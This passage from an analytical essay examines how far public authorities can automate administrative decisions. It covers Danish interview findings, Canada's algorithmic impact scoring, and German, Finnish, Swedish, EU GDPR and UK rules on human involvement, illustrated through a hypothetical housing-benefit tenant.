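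In *Automated decision-making and good administration* (2023), Roehl, who also devised the six types, asked people inside the Danish government how automation affects such qualities. He interviewed 11 senior policymakers, 17 middle managers and 15 consultants between July 2018 and April 2019. He asked which rules and norms of good administration came to mind, and grouped the answers under six values: carefulness, respect for individual rights, professionalism, trustworthiness, responsiveness and empowerment. Empowerment means helping people to manage their own affairs, for instance by giving them advice.

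Carefulness, which covers correct and equal treatment, seemed likely to benefit most from automation. Many interviewees were more sceptical of paper-based work than of software, and expected automation to bring fewer errors and faster decisions. Individual rights and responsiveness seemed most at risk, because authorities could monitor whole groups of people or firms instead of inspecting a sample as before, and standard web forms left little room for unusual cases.

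Even the carefulness of automated decisions depended on the accuracy of the data. One policymaker described a scheme whose automated calculations used the national income database "even though we knew those data are not always correct". The tenant's office would make the same choice if it accepted every wage in the tax records. That may be defensible if errors are rare and easy to correct, but somebody should make the choice knowingly, as the Danish officials apparently did, and tell claimants how to get a wrong figure changed.

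Roehl concludes that authorities can expect the risks to arise when they automate, whereas managers have to work for the benefits. For example, when software decides a claim alone, no official reads the tenant's personal details. That protects her privacy to some extent, but the protection is much stronger if the authority also restricts who can open her file. Losing feedback is a risk that arises by default, because an office that stops talking to claimants also stops hearing their everyday complaints until it sets up another channel, such as a panel of users.

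Authorities also traded one quality of a decision for another. Some interviewees believed that machine learning with a lot of data could produce very precise decisions, but their authorities chose simpler decision trees, which are sequences of explicit questions, because staff could explain the results. Roehl reports that no Danish authority based fully automated decisions on machine learning. Sometimes the qualities supported each other, and a few interviewees expected clearer and more predictable decisions to lead to fewer expensive complaints.

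All of this is evidence of what experienced insiders believe. Roehl did not measure error rates or interview claimants or frontline officials. He found his interviewees through personal referrals, and the consultants may have had a commercial interest in automation. I give the interviewees' worries somewhat more weight than their hopes, because most of them worked for the system they were criticising.

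They also didn't distinguish strongly between partial and full automation when describing the effects. Conticelli's findings in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* are consistent with this. She compares how different legal systems would treat two hypothetical cases, a fully automated welfare decision and a partly automated licence, and finds that algorithmic procedures may weaken the right to be heard and the right to adequate reasons. An office that lowers its level of automation therefore can't assume it has restored these qualities.

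### Do some sectors suit automation better?

If some kinds of decision suit software better than others, the effects of automation should differ between sectors. In *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, Putri and Syahrina (2026) looked for such differences in 21 empirical studies published from 2020 to 2025.

| Sector | Studies | Typical arrangement | Effect on officials' discretion |
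|---|---|---|---|
| Employment services | 4 | Software acts unless an official steps in | Much less |
| Social welfare and public health | 13 | Software suggests, an official approves or overrides | Less |
| Permits, licences and inspections | 2 | Software suggests, an official approves or overrides | Supported, with some loss |
| Courts | 1 | Software suggests, a judge decides | Supported, with some loss |
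| Policing and security | 1 | Software supplies information | Little change |

Putri and Syahrina attribute the pattern to how standardised the decisions were before automation. Employment services already sorted people into categories, so software could take over the sorting. Welfare decisions depend more on personal circumstances, and security decisions on incomplete and changing information.

The evidence for this ranking is thin. Two of the five rows are based on a single study each, and the review included only open-access articles in English, most of them about Europe. A single grade per sector also hides a lot of variation. For example, officials in Poland's employment service overrode the software in fewer than 4 percent of cases, while those in Portugal's continued to rely on their own judgement, partly because the system used data from 2009 and 2010 and fitted poorly into their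 work.

Poland is also a problem for the explanation, because its system scored jobseekers on criteria that weren't in the legislation, such as their motives for registering and their willingness to commute a long way. At least some of the standardisation therefore came with the software. Judging whether someone really wants a job isn't simple, and the fact that an office scored it doesn't show that it suited scoring.

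The column on discretion also does not measure quality. The review classes the software in the one court study as mainly supporting discretion, although staff who prepared cases predicted the judges' decisions correctly 67 percent of the time without it and 48 percent with it. In an American child welfare system, 80 percent of practitioners said the algorithm contradicted their expertise, and some caseworkers altered the scores they entered to obtain higher payments for foster carers.

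Danish cases suggest that the complexity of the individual decision matters more than the sector. Roehl's interviewees included some who worked with fully automated housing benefits and others who worked with partly automated child protection, both of which belong to social welfare. An ordinary housing claim depends largely on figures such as rent and income, while an official who uses DUBU to assess a vulnerable child has to understand the child's family. Employment is the most automated sector in the review, but officials still handle every Danish work-retention case.

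### Is discretion the right boundary?

Complexity and discretion often go together, which may be why the discretion test seems to work. Parycek and colleagues, who study Austrian and German law, examine decisions that involve one without the other.

Even a scheme without discretion can be hard to automate if the facts it depends on are missing, unreliable or difficult to establish. Austria can automate its family allowance because registers already hold the necessary facts. After a birth, the registry office records the child's data, software checks the conditions, and the parents receive the money without applying. A rule based on how many nights a week the child sleeps at each parent's home could be just as strict, but it would be harder to automate because no register holds that information.

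Strict rules also contain terms that somebody has to interpret. Parycek and colleagues note that "household" and "income" mean different things in different laws, and that a law may say "temporary" without setting a time limit. If the tenant's adult son sleeps on her sofa between jobs, a programmer has to decide whether he belongs to her household, much as the designers of the Dutch student grants software had to interpret the rules on travel expenses. Under the discretion test, the scheme would still count as safe to automate because it gives officials no discretion.

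Automation can reveal such gaps. Some of Roehl's interviewees thought that officials had discretion over certain terms, such as who counts as a person's "partner", only because lawmakers had drafted them carelessly. Someone had to define these terms properly before the decision could be automated. This is a benefit if the legislature supplies the definition, or if the authority publishes its own so that people can challenge it, but much less of one if the definition exists only in the code.

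An authority can turn some discretion into rules. Parycek and colleagues suggest that, if there are enough court decisions or past cases, it can derive criteria from them and weight each one, or ask a group of experts to do so. A rule-based program could then apply the criteria and output the reasons for each result. To assess "exceptional hardship", for example, the authority might give points for a recent bereavement, a disability and rent arrears, and grant extra help above a certain total.

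Lawyers would object that this "fetters" the discretion. When a statute requires an authority to consider each person's circumstances, the authority may not bind itself to a formula that ignores some of them. Mitrou and colleagues warn that uniform criteria can amount to an unlawful misuse of discretion. The office could partly meet the objection by letting the formula grant help but not refuse it. Everyone below the total would then go to an official, who could consider what the formula left out.

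Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, finds that the rules in the EU, the United States and Spain do not prohibit AI in discretionary decisions. He considers AI usable when the discretion involves correlations, provided that the authority adapts its duty of care, its reasons and the scope for judicial review. Estimating how likely a tenant is to fall behind on rent would probably qualify, but deciding how much the public should pay to reduce the risk of eviction is a value judgment.

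### What language models change

Mitrou and colleagues wrote their conditions in 2021, when free text was a serious obstacle to automation. A language model can now read the employer's letter and extract the statement that the extra shifts were a one-off. Suppliers seem to propose only limited uses for these models. Bundesdruckerei, the German federal printing company, which also sells digital services, proposes using them for communication and help with applications, and using software with fixed routines for rule-based checks.

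The difficulty with unstructured inputs was therefore mostly technical, although an office still has to measure how often a model misreads or omits something. Facts that nobody has written down remain a problem. If the tenant doesn't know that overtime matters, she may never mention it, and a model that reads files better won't find it. An official might ask her about it, as could a chatbot if its designers thought of the question.

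When it is unclear which law applies, only part of the work suits automation. A model can find the relevant provisions and set out the arguments for each interpretation, but the office has to adopt one and defend it in court. Once a court has ruled, software can apply the ruling to later claims.

When values compete, though, better software doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a model could perfectly predict what an experienced official would decide. It is hard to see what the official would add when working out the tenant's normal income. But in judging exceptional hardship, the model would repeat how officials weighed it in the past. The statute gives that choice to the authority now in office, which has to answer for the result and may want to be more generous after a sharp rise in rents.

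The authority could reply that it already made the choice when it approved the model and the weight given to each circumstance. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) describes this as a growing practice, in which authorities exercise discretion in advance through the algorithm. The practice has some merit, because voters and courts can examine one published rule more easily than thousands of separate judgements, and because officials' prejudices and moods can affect their decisions. I find the argument convincing for the general weights, such as how much rent arrears should count, but less so for a tenant whose circumstances the designers never considered, because nobody has exercised discretion in her case.

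An experiment could settle part of the disagreement. Mitrou and colleagues cite the legal scholar Hermstrüwer's proposal to replace the machine's decision with a human one in a large random sample of cases and study the differences. After six months, the office could use the tenant's payslips to check whether the official or the software had estimated her income better. For hardship, the experiment would show how often the two disagreed, but her payslips could not show which was right.

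## How is the impact on citizens turned into a required level of human control?

The criteria so far are whether people can describe the work fully and whether software does it well. An office can also consider how badly a wrong decision would hurt the tenant. Canada's federal government uses a score for this. A department that wants to automate a decision answers a questionnaire, and the total points determine whether software may decide alone.

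The rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers that oversees the management of federal departments, and the Secretariat is its staff. The directive took effect in April 2019, and new systems had to comply a year later. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists amendments in April 2021, April 2023 and June 2025.

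### Which systems need a score

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to any system that contributes to an administrative decision, even if an officer makes the final decision. This includes systems that only produce a score, a recommendation or a summary of the client's file. A language model that summarised the tenant's forty-page file would therefore need an assessment, although it would rank low on most of the scales described earlier.

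Programs that only do calculations or apply clear legal criteria, such as the guide's example of a minimum age of 18, are exempt from impact scoring. In the housing office, software that compared the tenant's savings with a fixed limit would need no score, even if the savings records were unreliable, while software that estimated her normal income would need one. Discretion therefore still helps determine which systems get an impact score.

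About 97 federal institutions have to comply with the directive. The Canada Revenue Agency does not, because its own statute excludes it, so the directive doesn't cover its tax assessments. Systems from before April 2020 are also exempt unless a department significantly modifies them.

### From answers to a level

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about safeguards. It sorts systems into four levels of impact on people's rights, health or well-being, and economic interests, and on the sustainability of an ecosystem. Impacts at each level also have a typical duration and degree of reversibility. For the tenant, a refusal that the office corrects within a week is brief and reversible, but if she loses her home before then, back payment won't return the flat to her.

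| Level | Impact | Typical effects | Share of maximum score | Points out of 169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | 0–25% | 0–42 |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | 26–50% | 44–84 |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | 87–126 |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | 129–169 |

The last column converts the percentages into whole points. The published ranges leave small gaps. For example, 85 points is 50.3 percent, which falls between two ranges. The online form presumably closes these gaps by rounding.

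The calculation has four steps:

1. Add the points from the risk questions. The total is the raw impact score, with a maximum of 169.
2. Add the points from the questions about safeguards. The total is the mitigation score, with a maximum of 77.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80 percent of its maximum, which means 62 points or more, subtract 15 percent from the raw impact score. Otherwise subtract nothing. The result is the current score.
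4. Divide the current score by 169 and look up the level.

A department gets the full deduction if it scores at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, and no deduction otherwise. Consultations account for only 10 of the 77 points, so a department could score zero for consultation and still earn the deduction through its other safeguards.

A department completes the questionnaire when it starts to design a system and again before the system goes into use. It also has to update the answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. A department can lower a system's level only through a new assessment, not by carrying out the measures that the level requires.

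### What each level requires

The table gives the main requirements in the directive's 2023 wording.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a system is involved | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As level III |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Individual explanation with every refusal | As level II | As level II |
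| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Special approval | None | None | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |

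The line between impact levels II and III matters most for human control. At levels I and II, a department may use any of the ten levels of automation from the engineering scale. From level III up, a person must make the final decision, which leaves only automation levels 1 to 5. The department must also build in specific points at which people intervene earlier in the process.

Level 5, where the official clicks "approve" on a refusal that the software prepared, would apparently satisfy the 2023 wording. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed stricter requirements for the next amendment. At impact levels III and IV, people would have to review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness, and be able to override it. At levels I and II, software could still decide without anyone's direct involvement, but people would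 take part in quality assurance and could override its decisions. The proposals also extended notice to level I.

In June 2025, the government adopted an amendment that it says strengthens transparency, senior officials' accountability, and testing and monitoring. The Secretariat's 2026 page on the questionnaire still lists the extent of human involvement among the requirements that increase with the level.

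### A permit and a refusal

Two invented systems show how the scoring works. The first issues permits to wedding photographers for work in a national park, after judging whether a shoot would disturb other visitors. The second estimates tenants' normal income and refuses housing benefit to those above the limit. The directive would not cover a local housing office, but the questionnaire can be applied to one as an exercise. The maximum scores are real, but the scores for the two systems are made up.

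| Risk area | Maximum | Photography permit | Benefit refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 4 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 3 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Impact | 52 | 5 | 29 |
| Data | 55 | 8 | 21 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 27 (16%) | 84 (49.7%) |
| Level | | I | II |

With few safeguards, neither system gets the deduction. Software may issue the permits and the refusals without an official.

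Suppose the housing office had answered that the effects of a refusal are likely to be reversible. It then learns that some refused tenants lose their homes before their appeals are heard, and changes the answer to "difficult to reverse". If this adds three points, the score rises to 87, or 51.5 percent. That moves the system to level III, where an official has to make every final decision. Three more points would not change the photography permit's level, since it would need 17 more to reach level II.

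If the office then raised its mitigation score from 61 to 62, perhaps by improving its audit records, it would get the 15 percent deduction. The system's score would fall from 87 to about 74, or 44 percent, and the system would return to level II. For every system with a raw score from 87 to 99, enough safeguards remove the requirement for a human decision.

The deduction has some merit, because good data and a quick appeal process make mistakes rarer and easier to correct, and may protect the tenant better than a hurried official would. But the office gets the deduction for having procedures, whether or not they have reduced wrong refusals. The deduction would be more convincing if it depended on a measured error rate, at least for systems that would otherwise need an official.

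### How departments have used it

Many of the published cases concern immigration. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) had published seven assessments by December 2023, according to *CIMM* (2023), its reply to a parliamentary question. Two of them put the systems for spouses applying from within Canada and for visitor visas from abroad at level II. Others from the department have since appeared on the Open Government Portal, including one on facial recognition for passports in August 2025 and one on study permit extensions in November 2025.

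IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers a system for work permits, including those for recent graduates. The system sorts applications and makes positive findings of eligibility, meaning that an applicant meets the permit's conditions. It had a raw impact score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35. It received no deduction, so its current score was also 52, which put it at level II.

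Another of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concerns a machine-learning model that helps staff manage benefit claims. The model scored 30, again without a deduction, which put it at only level I. The directive therefore required no peer review of the model and no notice to the people whose claims it sorted. Officers make random manual checks and recalculate a claim if the client asks about it.

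These totals are hard to compare with scores from the current questionnaire. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 questions about risks and 34 about safeguards, so the same system might get a different total today.

The visitor visa system has less automation than its level allows. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* explains that software approves the eligibility of routine applicants. An officer then checks whether they are admissible, for example on security grounds, and makes the final decision. One example of a routine applicant, given in IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), is someone whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. The software sorts the remaining applications by complexity and passes them to officers.

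At level II, the directive would have let the department leave out the officer at the end. The required level of human control is a minimum, and a department may have other reasons to exceed it.

Published assessments show how departments scored their systems, but not whether the scores were right or whether applicants found the process fair. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) examines the visitor visa assessment alongside the experience of applicants in different countries, and describes asymmetries in accountability between the two sides.

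### Can a department score itself?

The department that wants to automate a decision also fills in the questionnaire. The housing office at 87 points would have to pay officials to decide every claim, and it could avoid that expense by lowering its score by three points. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, reports that tools comparable to Canada's from the government of Dubai and from Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana also rely on self-assessment.

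A department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the option with the lowest score, which makes the incentive worse. An office that had never studied what happens to refused tenants could therefore get a lower risk score than one that had. On the questions about safeguards, the same instruction makes the department lose mitigation points. For the risk questions, it would be safer to give an unknown answer the highest score until the department found out.

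The government's main response is to have departments publish their assessments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a staff paper that preceded the 2023 amendment, recommended that they do so before using a system, and the amended directive requires it. Anyone can then dispute an answer, at least in principle. Departments must also be ready to supply documents that support their answers.

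Peer review is a stronger check. The immigration department built a model to assess the eligibility of some young people applying to work in Canada under an exchange programme. The department's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* summarises a review by data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. One purpose of the review was to validate the immigration department's impact assessment. The reviewers worked for the same government, but their ministry didn't need the model to process applications.

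The visitor visa system had a weaker review. The record for IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* of that system includes a 2018 National Research Council report, from the year before the directive took effect, and a note that the report doesn't cover everything the directive requires. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) now sets out a common process, which should make later reviews more consistent.

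The larger gap is at level I, where the directive requires no peer review, so a department that mistakenly gives a system this score avoids the review that might have found the mistake. Reviewing a random sample of level I systems would be an inexpensive remedy, since departments would not know in advance which ones the reviewers would pick.

The 2024 proposals would have given the Secretariat more to check. A senior official would approve each assessment, the peer reviewers would examine it, and the department would send the Secretariat a summary of how the system met the requirements. But the proposed text left out the earlier section on the consequences of non-compliance, and the extra reporting would help only if someone read the reports and could act on them.

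### Can a total hide a severe harm?

Adding up points causes a different problem, even if every department answers honestly. The 20 questions about impact, which cover rights, health, income and reversibility, are worth at most 52 points, or 31 percent of the total. A system with the worst possible answer to every one would still be at level II if it scored nothing elsewhere. The full 8 points for the type of decision would bring it to only 36 percent. A human decision would be required only if the system scored at least 27 more points on questions about matters such as the project, the algorithm and the data.

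The data questions are worth 55 points, slightly more than the impact questions. No system can reach level IV without scoring some points on the data questions. A simple program that uses little data could do irreversible harm and still score lower than a complex one that causes only inconvenience.

Scores in the different areas are likely to rise together in practice, because systems that affect people severely often use personal data and serve vulnerable groups, and both raise the score. The housing office's system reached level III with 32 impact points, well short of the maximum, but only narrowly. A version with simpler technology might have stayed at level II, although an eviction would be just as harmful.

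Harm to a few people is even easier to miss. If one refusal in a thousand leads to an eviction, an office can truthfully answer that the effects of a refusal are usually reversible. The questionnaire partly addresses this with questions about people with disabilities and about how the system performs for clients with different identities. At level II and above, departments also carry out a Gender-based Analysis Plus, which examines effects on different population groups. These measures are more likely to help if the evicted tenants share a recorded characteristic than if all they have in common is an unusual month at work.

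The government's revisions have mostly added detail. In 2025 it introduced more specific questions about systems, algorithms and impacts, and more space for explanations. The explanations may help a reviewer, but more questions don't solve the problem of adding up the answers, because a larger maximum makes each severe answer a smaller share of the score.

The 2024 proposals also rewrote the descriptions of the four levels. The 2023 text describes the levels by the decision's effects, so a refusal that leads irreversibly to homelessness seems to fit level III or IV, regardless of its score. The proposed descriptions add the type of technology, the clients and the sensitivity of the data. They match the questionnaire better but emphasize the harm less.

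A more direct solution would be to set a system at level III or above, regardless of its total score, whenever the department answered that a decision could have severe and irreversible effects. But officials would then have to decide many harmless cases to catch a few dangerous ones. An office could reduce that burden by assessing refusals separately from grants, which software could still issue, as in the Swedish driving-licence system.

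Other designs rely less on a single total score. *Administration by Algorithm* (Bannister and Connolly, 2020) classifies public-sector algorithms and sets out a framework for managing their risks that covers accountability and regulation. A government could use such a classification to treat benefit refusals as a separate type, whatever their score for data.

In 2021, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin, published a tool for public authorities that uses two checklists. The first identifies the ethical concerns a system raises, and the second guides the authority through a report on them. An eviction risk would appear in the report as a separate item, and a good score for data quality couldn't cancel it out. But the tool doesn't set a required level of human control, so the housing office would still have to decide whether an official must approve each refusal.

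## What level of automation does the law allow?

Canada's directive scores each system and uses the score to set the human role. European lawmakers have mostly written rules about the decision itself. German and Finnish laws allow full automation under certain conditions, and Swedish law allows it in general. How data protection law applies in the EU and the UK depends on whether a person genuinely took part in the decision. A housing office in Germany, Finland or Sweden has to follow both its national procedure law and the EU's data protection rules.

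### Germany: a legal basis and no discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, as reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority make a decision without any official taking part if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". An authority has discretion when it can choose what to do once a case meets the legal conditions, such as how much extra help to give. It has a margin of appreciation when the courts let it make the final judgement on whether a case meets those conditions, as they largely do with exam marks.

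In *Germany*, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) find that German authorities have made little use of full automation, partly because the law is restrictive. Their examples are vehicle registration and notices for the broadcasting fee, which households pay to fund public broadcasters. The provision for the fee, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets the regional broadcasters automate their notices but repeats the ban on automating decisions that involve discretion or a margin of appreciation.

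Because section 35a requires a separate legal provision, the legislature rather than the agencies chooses which procedures to automate. The legislature can also depart from section 35a, since more specific laws override the general Act. A new statute could therefore allow software to make a discretionary decision. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe the section as primarily a limit and a caution for the legislature itself.

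The ban on automating discretionary decisions also doesn't cover some difficult judgements. A term such as "prevailing public interest" leaves the authority no margin of judgement if the courts can fully review how it applied the term. Section 35a would then seem to allow automation, although algorithms can't weigh the interests involved. Some scholars want to rule out automation for such terms too, but the section's legislative history doesn't support them. In other cases an authority has legal discretion but little in practice, because internal guidelines already set out how officials should use it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer consider this a borderline case for automation. A points formula for "exceptional hardship" would probably be one too.

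But Germany's best-known limit on automation doesn't apply to the tenant, because housing benefit belongs to social law, which has a different rule. Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. It doesn't exclude discretionary decisions or require a further statute. Guckelberger (2024) points out in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that the administration itself decides whether to automate. The tax code has a similar rule for tax assessments.

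An authority that automates its decisions must also consider relevant facts that she provides, even if the automated process would not have picked them up. The office can't lawfully ignore her if she writes that her extra shifts were a one-off.

Tax law makes this kind of protection easier to use. Taxpayers can have an official look at their return by filling in a special section of it. Officials also check a random selection of returns and any that a risk management system flags using confidential criteria. The Social Code doesn't specify how someone can ask for an official, so the housing office would have to provide its own way to do so.

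Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 requires authorities to check their decision-making algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, instead of banning the automation of discretionary decisions. Authorities must also offer advice, information and hearings in non-digital form, with easy-to-find contact details. This approach depends more on the authority's diligence, but it covers faults that the discretion test misses, such as an outdated formula.

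A breach of section 35a may have little effect. Scholars tend to regard an automated decision without the required legal basis as unlawful but not void, partly because full and partial automation are hard to distinguish. A court may even disregard the breach as an error of form. If software unlawfully refuses a permit application that did not meet the legal requirements, the applicant could therefore prove the breach and still not get the permit. The breach is more serious if the decision required discretion, and may then make the decision void.

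These rules do little to restrict decision support. German law has no strong barriers to software that prepares or suggests a decision, as long as an official takes part.

### Finland: rules written by people

Finland's more detailed rules, which Parliament approved in February 2023, apply when software concludes a case without a person reviewing and approving the result. The Swedish-language text is Eduskunta's *Riksdagens svar RSv 303/2022 rd*.

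An authority may automate such a decision if the case requires no individual judgement, or if an official has already made the necessary judgement. In the tenant's claim, an official could decide whether last month's wage was typical, and software could then calculate and issue the result. The law thus allows arrangements like the Swedish student loan system. For at least five years, the authority must be able to show which rules the software applied and at which stages a person took part.

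The software must follow "processing rules", which the law defines as rules a person has drawn up in advance. A model that learned its own rules from old claims would not qualify. Hirvonen (2023), a doctoral researcher in law, likewise wrote that the bill covered only rule-based systems and full automation. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, says the rules took effect on 1 May 2023 and that it doesn't use learning AI in its automated decisions. An authority could presumably still use machine learning to look for useful rules, as long as a person wrote them down and checked them.

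Before using a system, the authority must formally decide to introduce it and publish that decision on its website. The documentation must explain how the system avoids discrimination, establishes the facts, hears the parties and gives reasons. Someone must check that the rules are lawful, and the authority must name people responsible for quality and for correcting errors. Public employees who do this work face criminal liability much as other officials do. A court can also find out who approved a program's rules.

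The notice sent to the tenant must state that software decided her claim. She can ask for a free review, and a person must decide it. The authority doesn't have to offer a review if it has granted what she asked for and no other party is affected.

Finland has since made an exception for customs. According to Finnish Customs, software has been allowed since January 2024 to grant a request for review that contains a new claim or new evidence, but a customs official must issue any decision that goes against the customer, much as with Swedish driving licences.

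### Sweden: general permission

Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, published in Svensk författningssamling as *Förvaltningslag* (2017), took effect in July 2018. Under section 28, an official may make a decision alone, several officials may make it jointly, or the authority may make it automatically. The section doesn't exclude discretion or learned models, although other laws can set different rules, and some municipal cases fall outside it.

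The authority's other duties still apply when a decision is automated. It must investigate each case as far as its nature requires. It must also show a party all the material that matters for the decision and give them time to comment, unless this is obviously unnecessary. If the decision affects someone more than slightly, the authority must normally state the provisions it applied and the facts that determined the outcome.

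The duty to let people comment could help the tenant more than an official's approval would. Before a refusal, she would see that the office had taken last month's wage as her normal income, and she is the person most likely to notice the mistake. But she would have to realise why the figure mattered, and the office would have to read her reply.

Under the Swedish approach, an authority may automate any step it can carry out lawfully, but it gets little guidance on which steps those are. The Act doesn't require a notice to state that software made the decision, so the tenant has to rely on data protection law to find that out.

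### Article 22 of the GDPR: was a person involved?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The article therefore covers the decision to refuse the tenant. A French law of 1978 had already barred court decisions that assessed someone's behaviour solely by automated processing.

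There are three exceptions. Software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A housing office would normally need legal authorisation, because a tenant who can't pay her rent has little freedom to refuse consent. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health.

A person's rights depend on which exception applies. When a decision rests on contract or consent, Article 22 guarantees human intervention and a chance to express a view and contest the result. When it rests on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, such as Finland's right to a review by a person. Sweden's section 28 contains no safeguards of its own, so its defenders would have to point to duties elsewhere in the Act and to the right of appeal.

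EU data protection authorities have interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition, so the tenant doesn't have to invoke it. According to Rijo, the European Commission later tried to change that interpretation. Rijo's October 2026 explainer still presents the three exceptions as current law.

Most disputes are about the word "solely". In guidelines from 2017, the authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". Article 22 therefore still applies if an official approves every refusal without looking at the claim. On the ten-level scale, a level 5 system legally counts as fully automated if officials approve its decisions carelessly, and a level 6 system probably does too if nobody uses the veto.

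Companies that breach the law can face large fines. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports that the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 in August 2026. The authority found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software deactivated the accounts of drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low ratings, without meaningful human involvement. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France. The authority says Uber has since changed its practices, but Uber disputes the findings and has appealed.

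### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that produces scores predicting how likely people are to repay their debts. It supplies these scores to clients such as banks and landlords, who decide whether to offer a loan or lease. SCHUFA could therefore argue that it only supported decisions that other people made.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, since SCHUFA could deny having decided anything and the bank might be unable to explain the score.

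The judgment concerned a private company, but public bodies also pass information to each other. Suppose the tax authority scored every tenant's risk of undeclared income, and the housing office nearly always refused people with high scores. On the court's reasoning, the tax authority would be making automated decisions when it produced the scores, even though a housing official signed each refusal. The tax authority would therefore need one of the three exceptions. The ruling probably doesn't extend to a recorded wage, because that isn't a prediction about the tenant.

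The line between decision support and full automation therefore depends partly on what people do with the output. The same score can be decision support in an office that investigates each case and an automated decision in one that doesn't. Røhl graded systems by how they are used in practice for much the same reason. This is awkward in law for the body that produces the score, because its duties depend on how officials it may never meet use that score.

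Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer support the aim of the judgment but report a serious criticism of it. A court could establish fairly objectively whether any person had intervened, but how much a score influenced that person is harder to prove, so the wider protection may be less certain. The tenant would have to show what happened in an official's mind. Statistics about the office could help her, but even if officials very rarely overrode the score, that might only be because it was usually right.

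A person affected by an automated decision can ask how it was made. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that relies on a trade secret must submit the matter to the competent authority or court rather than refuse to answer. However, a government office may deny that it made an automated decision at all.

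### The UK: meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but it has now replaced Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* introduced Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*).

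Under these articles, a British housing office no longer needs to fit an ordinary automated refusal into one of the three exceptions. It has to tell the tenant about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the decision uses sensitive data, for example about a disability, the office needs her explicit consent, or a legal or contractual ground together with a substantial public interest.

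The new law also defines a "solely" automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the critical question is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it.

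"Discretion" here has to include more than legal discretion, because otherwise no official could be meaningfully involved in a benefit that follows a formula. An official in the housing office who could only confirm the arithmetic would have no real influence, so discretion would have to include freedom to question the income figure, ask for payslips and reject the software's result.

The same Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A refusal that goes out on Friday unless an official stops it would not be entirely automated, because an official could have stopped it, even if none did. Under the ordinary test, an unused veto would hardly count as meaningful involvement.

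The timing of human review also matters. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on London local government, notes that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also a compliance task in its own right. An official who examines the claim before the decision can take the decision outside the rules on automated decisions, and the tenant benefits from this review even if she never complains. If an official looks at the decision later because she complained, that review is one of the safeguards the rules require.

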